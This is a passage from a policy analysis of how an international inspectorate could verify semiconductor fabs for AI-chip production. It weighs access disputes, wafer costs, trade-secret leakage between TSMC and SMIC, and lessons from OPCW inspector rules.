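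The panel would rule on what the inspectors may see, not on whether the state has cheated. If the operator still refused, the inspectors would record an uncertainty, and the product in question would count as an AI chip until the operator proved otherwise. The fab would have to stop making it but could keep its other lines running. At the price assumed earlier of $20,000 a wafer, spoiling a carrier of 25 wafers would cost $500,000. An honest fab could afford that occasionally, and the agreement could compensate it if the inspectors' suspicion proved wrong.

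### Could inspectors help a rival?

Chipmakers mainly fear that an inspector will remember something useful and pass it to a competitor, which erasing the inspector's laptop would not prevent. Such a leak matters more between TSMC and SMIC than between most chemical companies, because the Taiwanese and Chinese governments see chip technology as a source of national power.

Fabs already let in engineers from equipment suppliers, who also service machines at competing chipmakers. Confidentiality agreements limit what these engineers can pass on. But a chipmaker chooses its suppliers and can sue them or switch to others. It would have much less power over an inspector protected by a foreign government.

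Inspectors would see only a small part of what a rival needs to copy an advanced process. The process depends on the settings for hundreds of steps and on years of experience in correcting faults, which inspectors can't learn by reading serial numbers. But a specialist might learn something from the choice and arrangement of machines, so equipment covers and fixed inspection routes would have to hide as much of this as possible.

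The OPCW's thousands of industry inspections show that companies can tolerate regular visits. They are weaker evidence that trade secrets stay safe, since a company may never discover that a leak helped a competitor improve. Most chemical plants also have less confidential information to protect than a leading fab.

States could also reject individual inspectors in advance, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments that host TSMC's fabs could refuse anyone who had worked for SMIC, and China could refuse former TSMC employees. The agreement would need to limit refusals, or a government could reject every competent candidate.

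Former inspectors may be a greater risk than serving ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the OPCW loses experienced people because it limits inspectors to seven years in the job. At a chip inspectorate, the same rule would regularly send people who knew several companies' fabs back onto the job market. Longer careers, good pensions and a ban on working for chipmakers for some years afterwards would reduce the risk, though the ban would be hard to enforce in a country that wanted to hire them.
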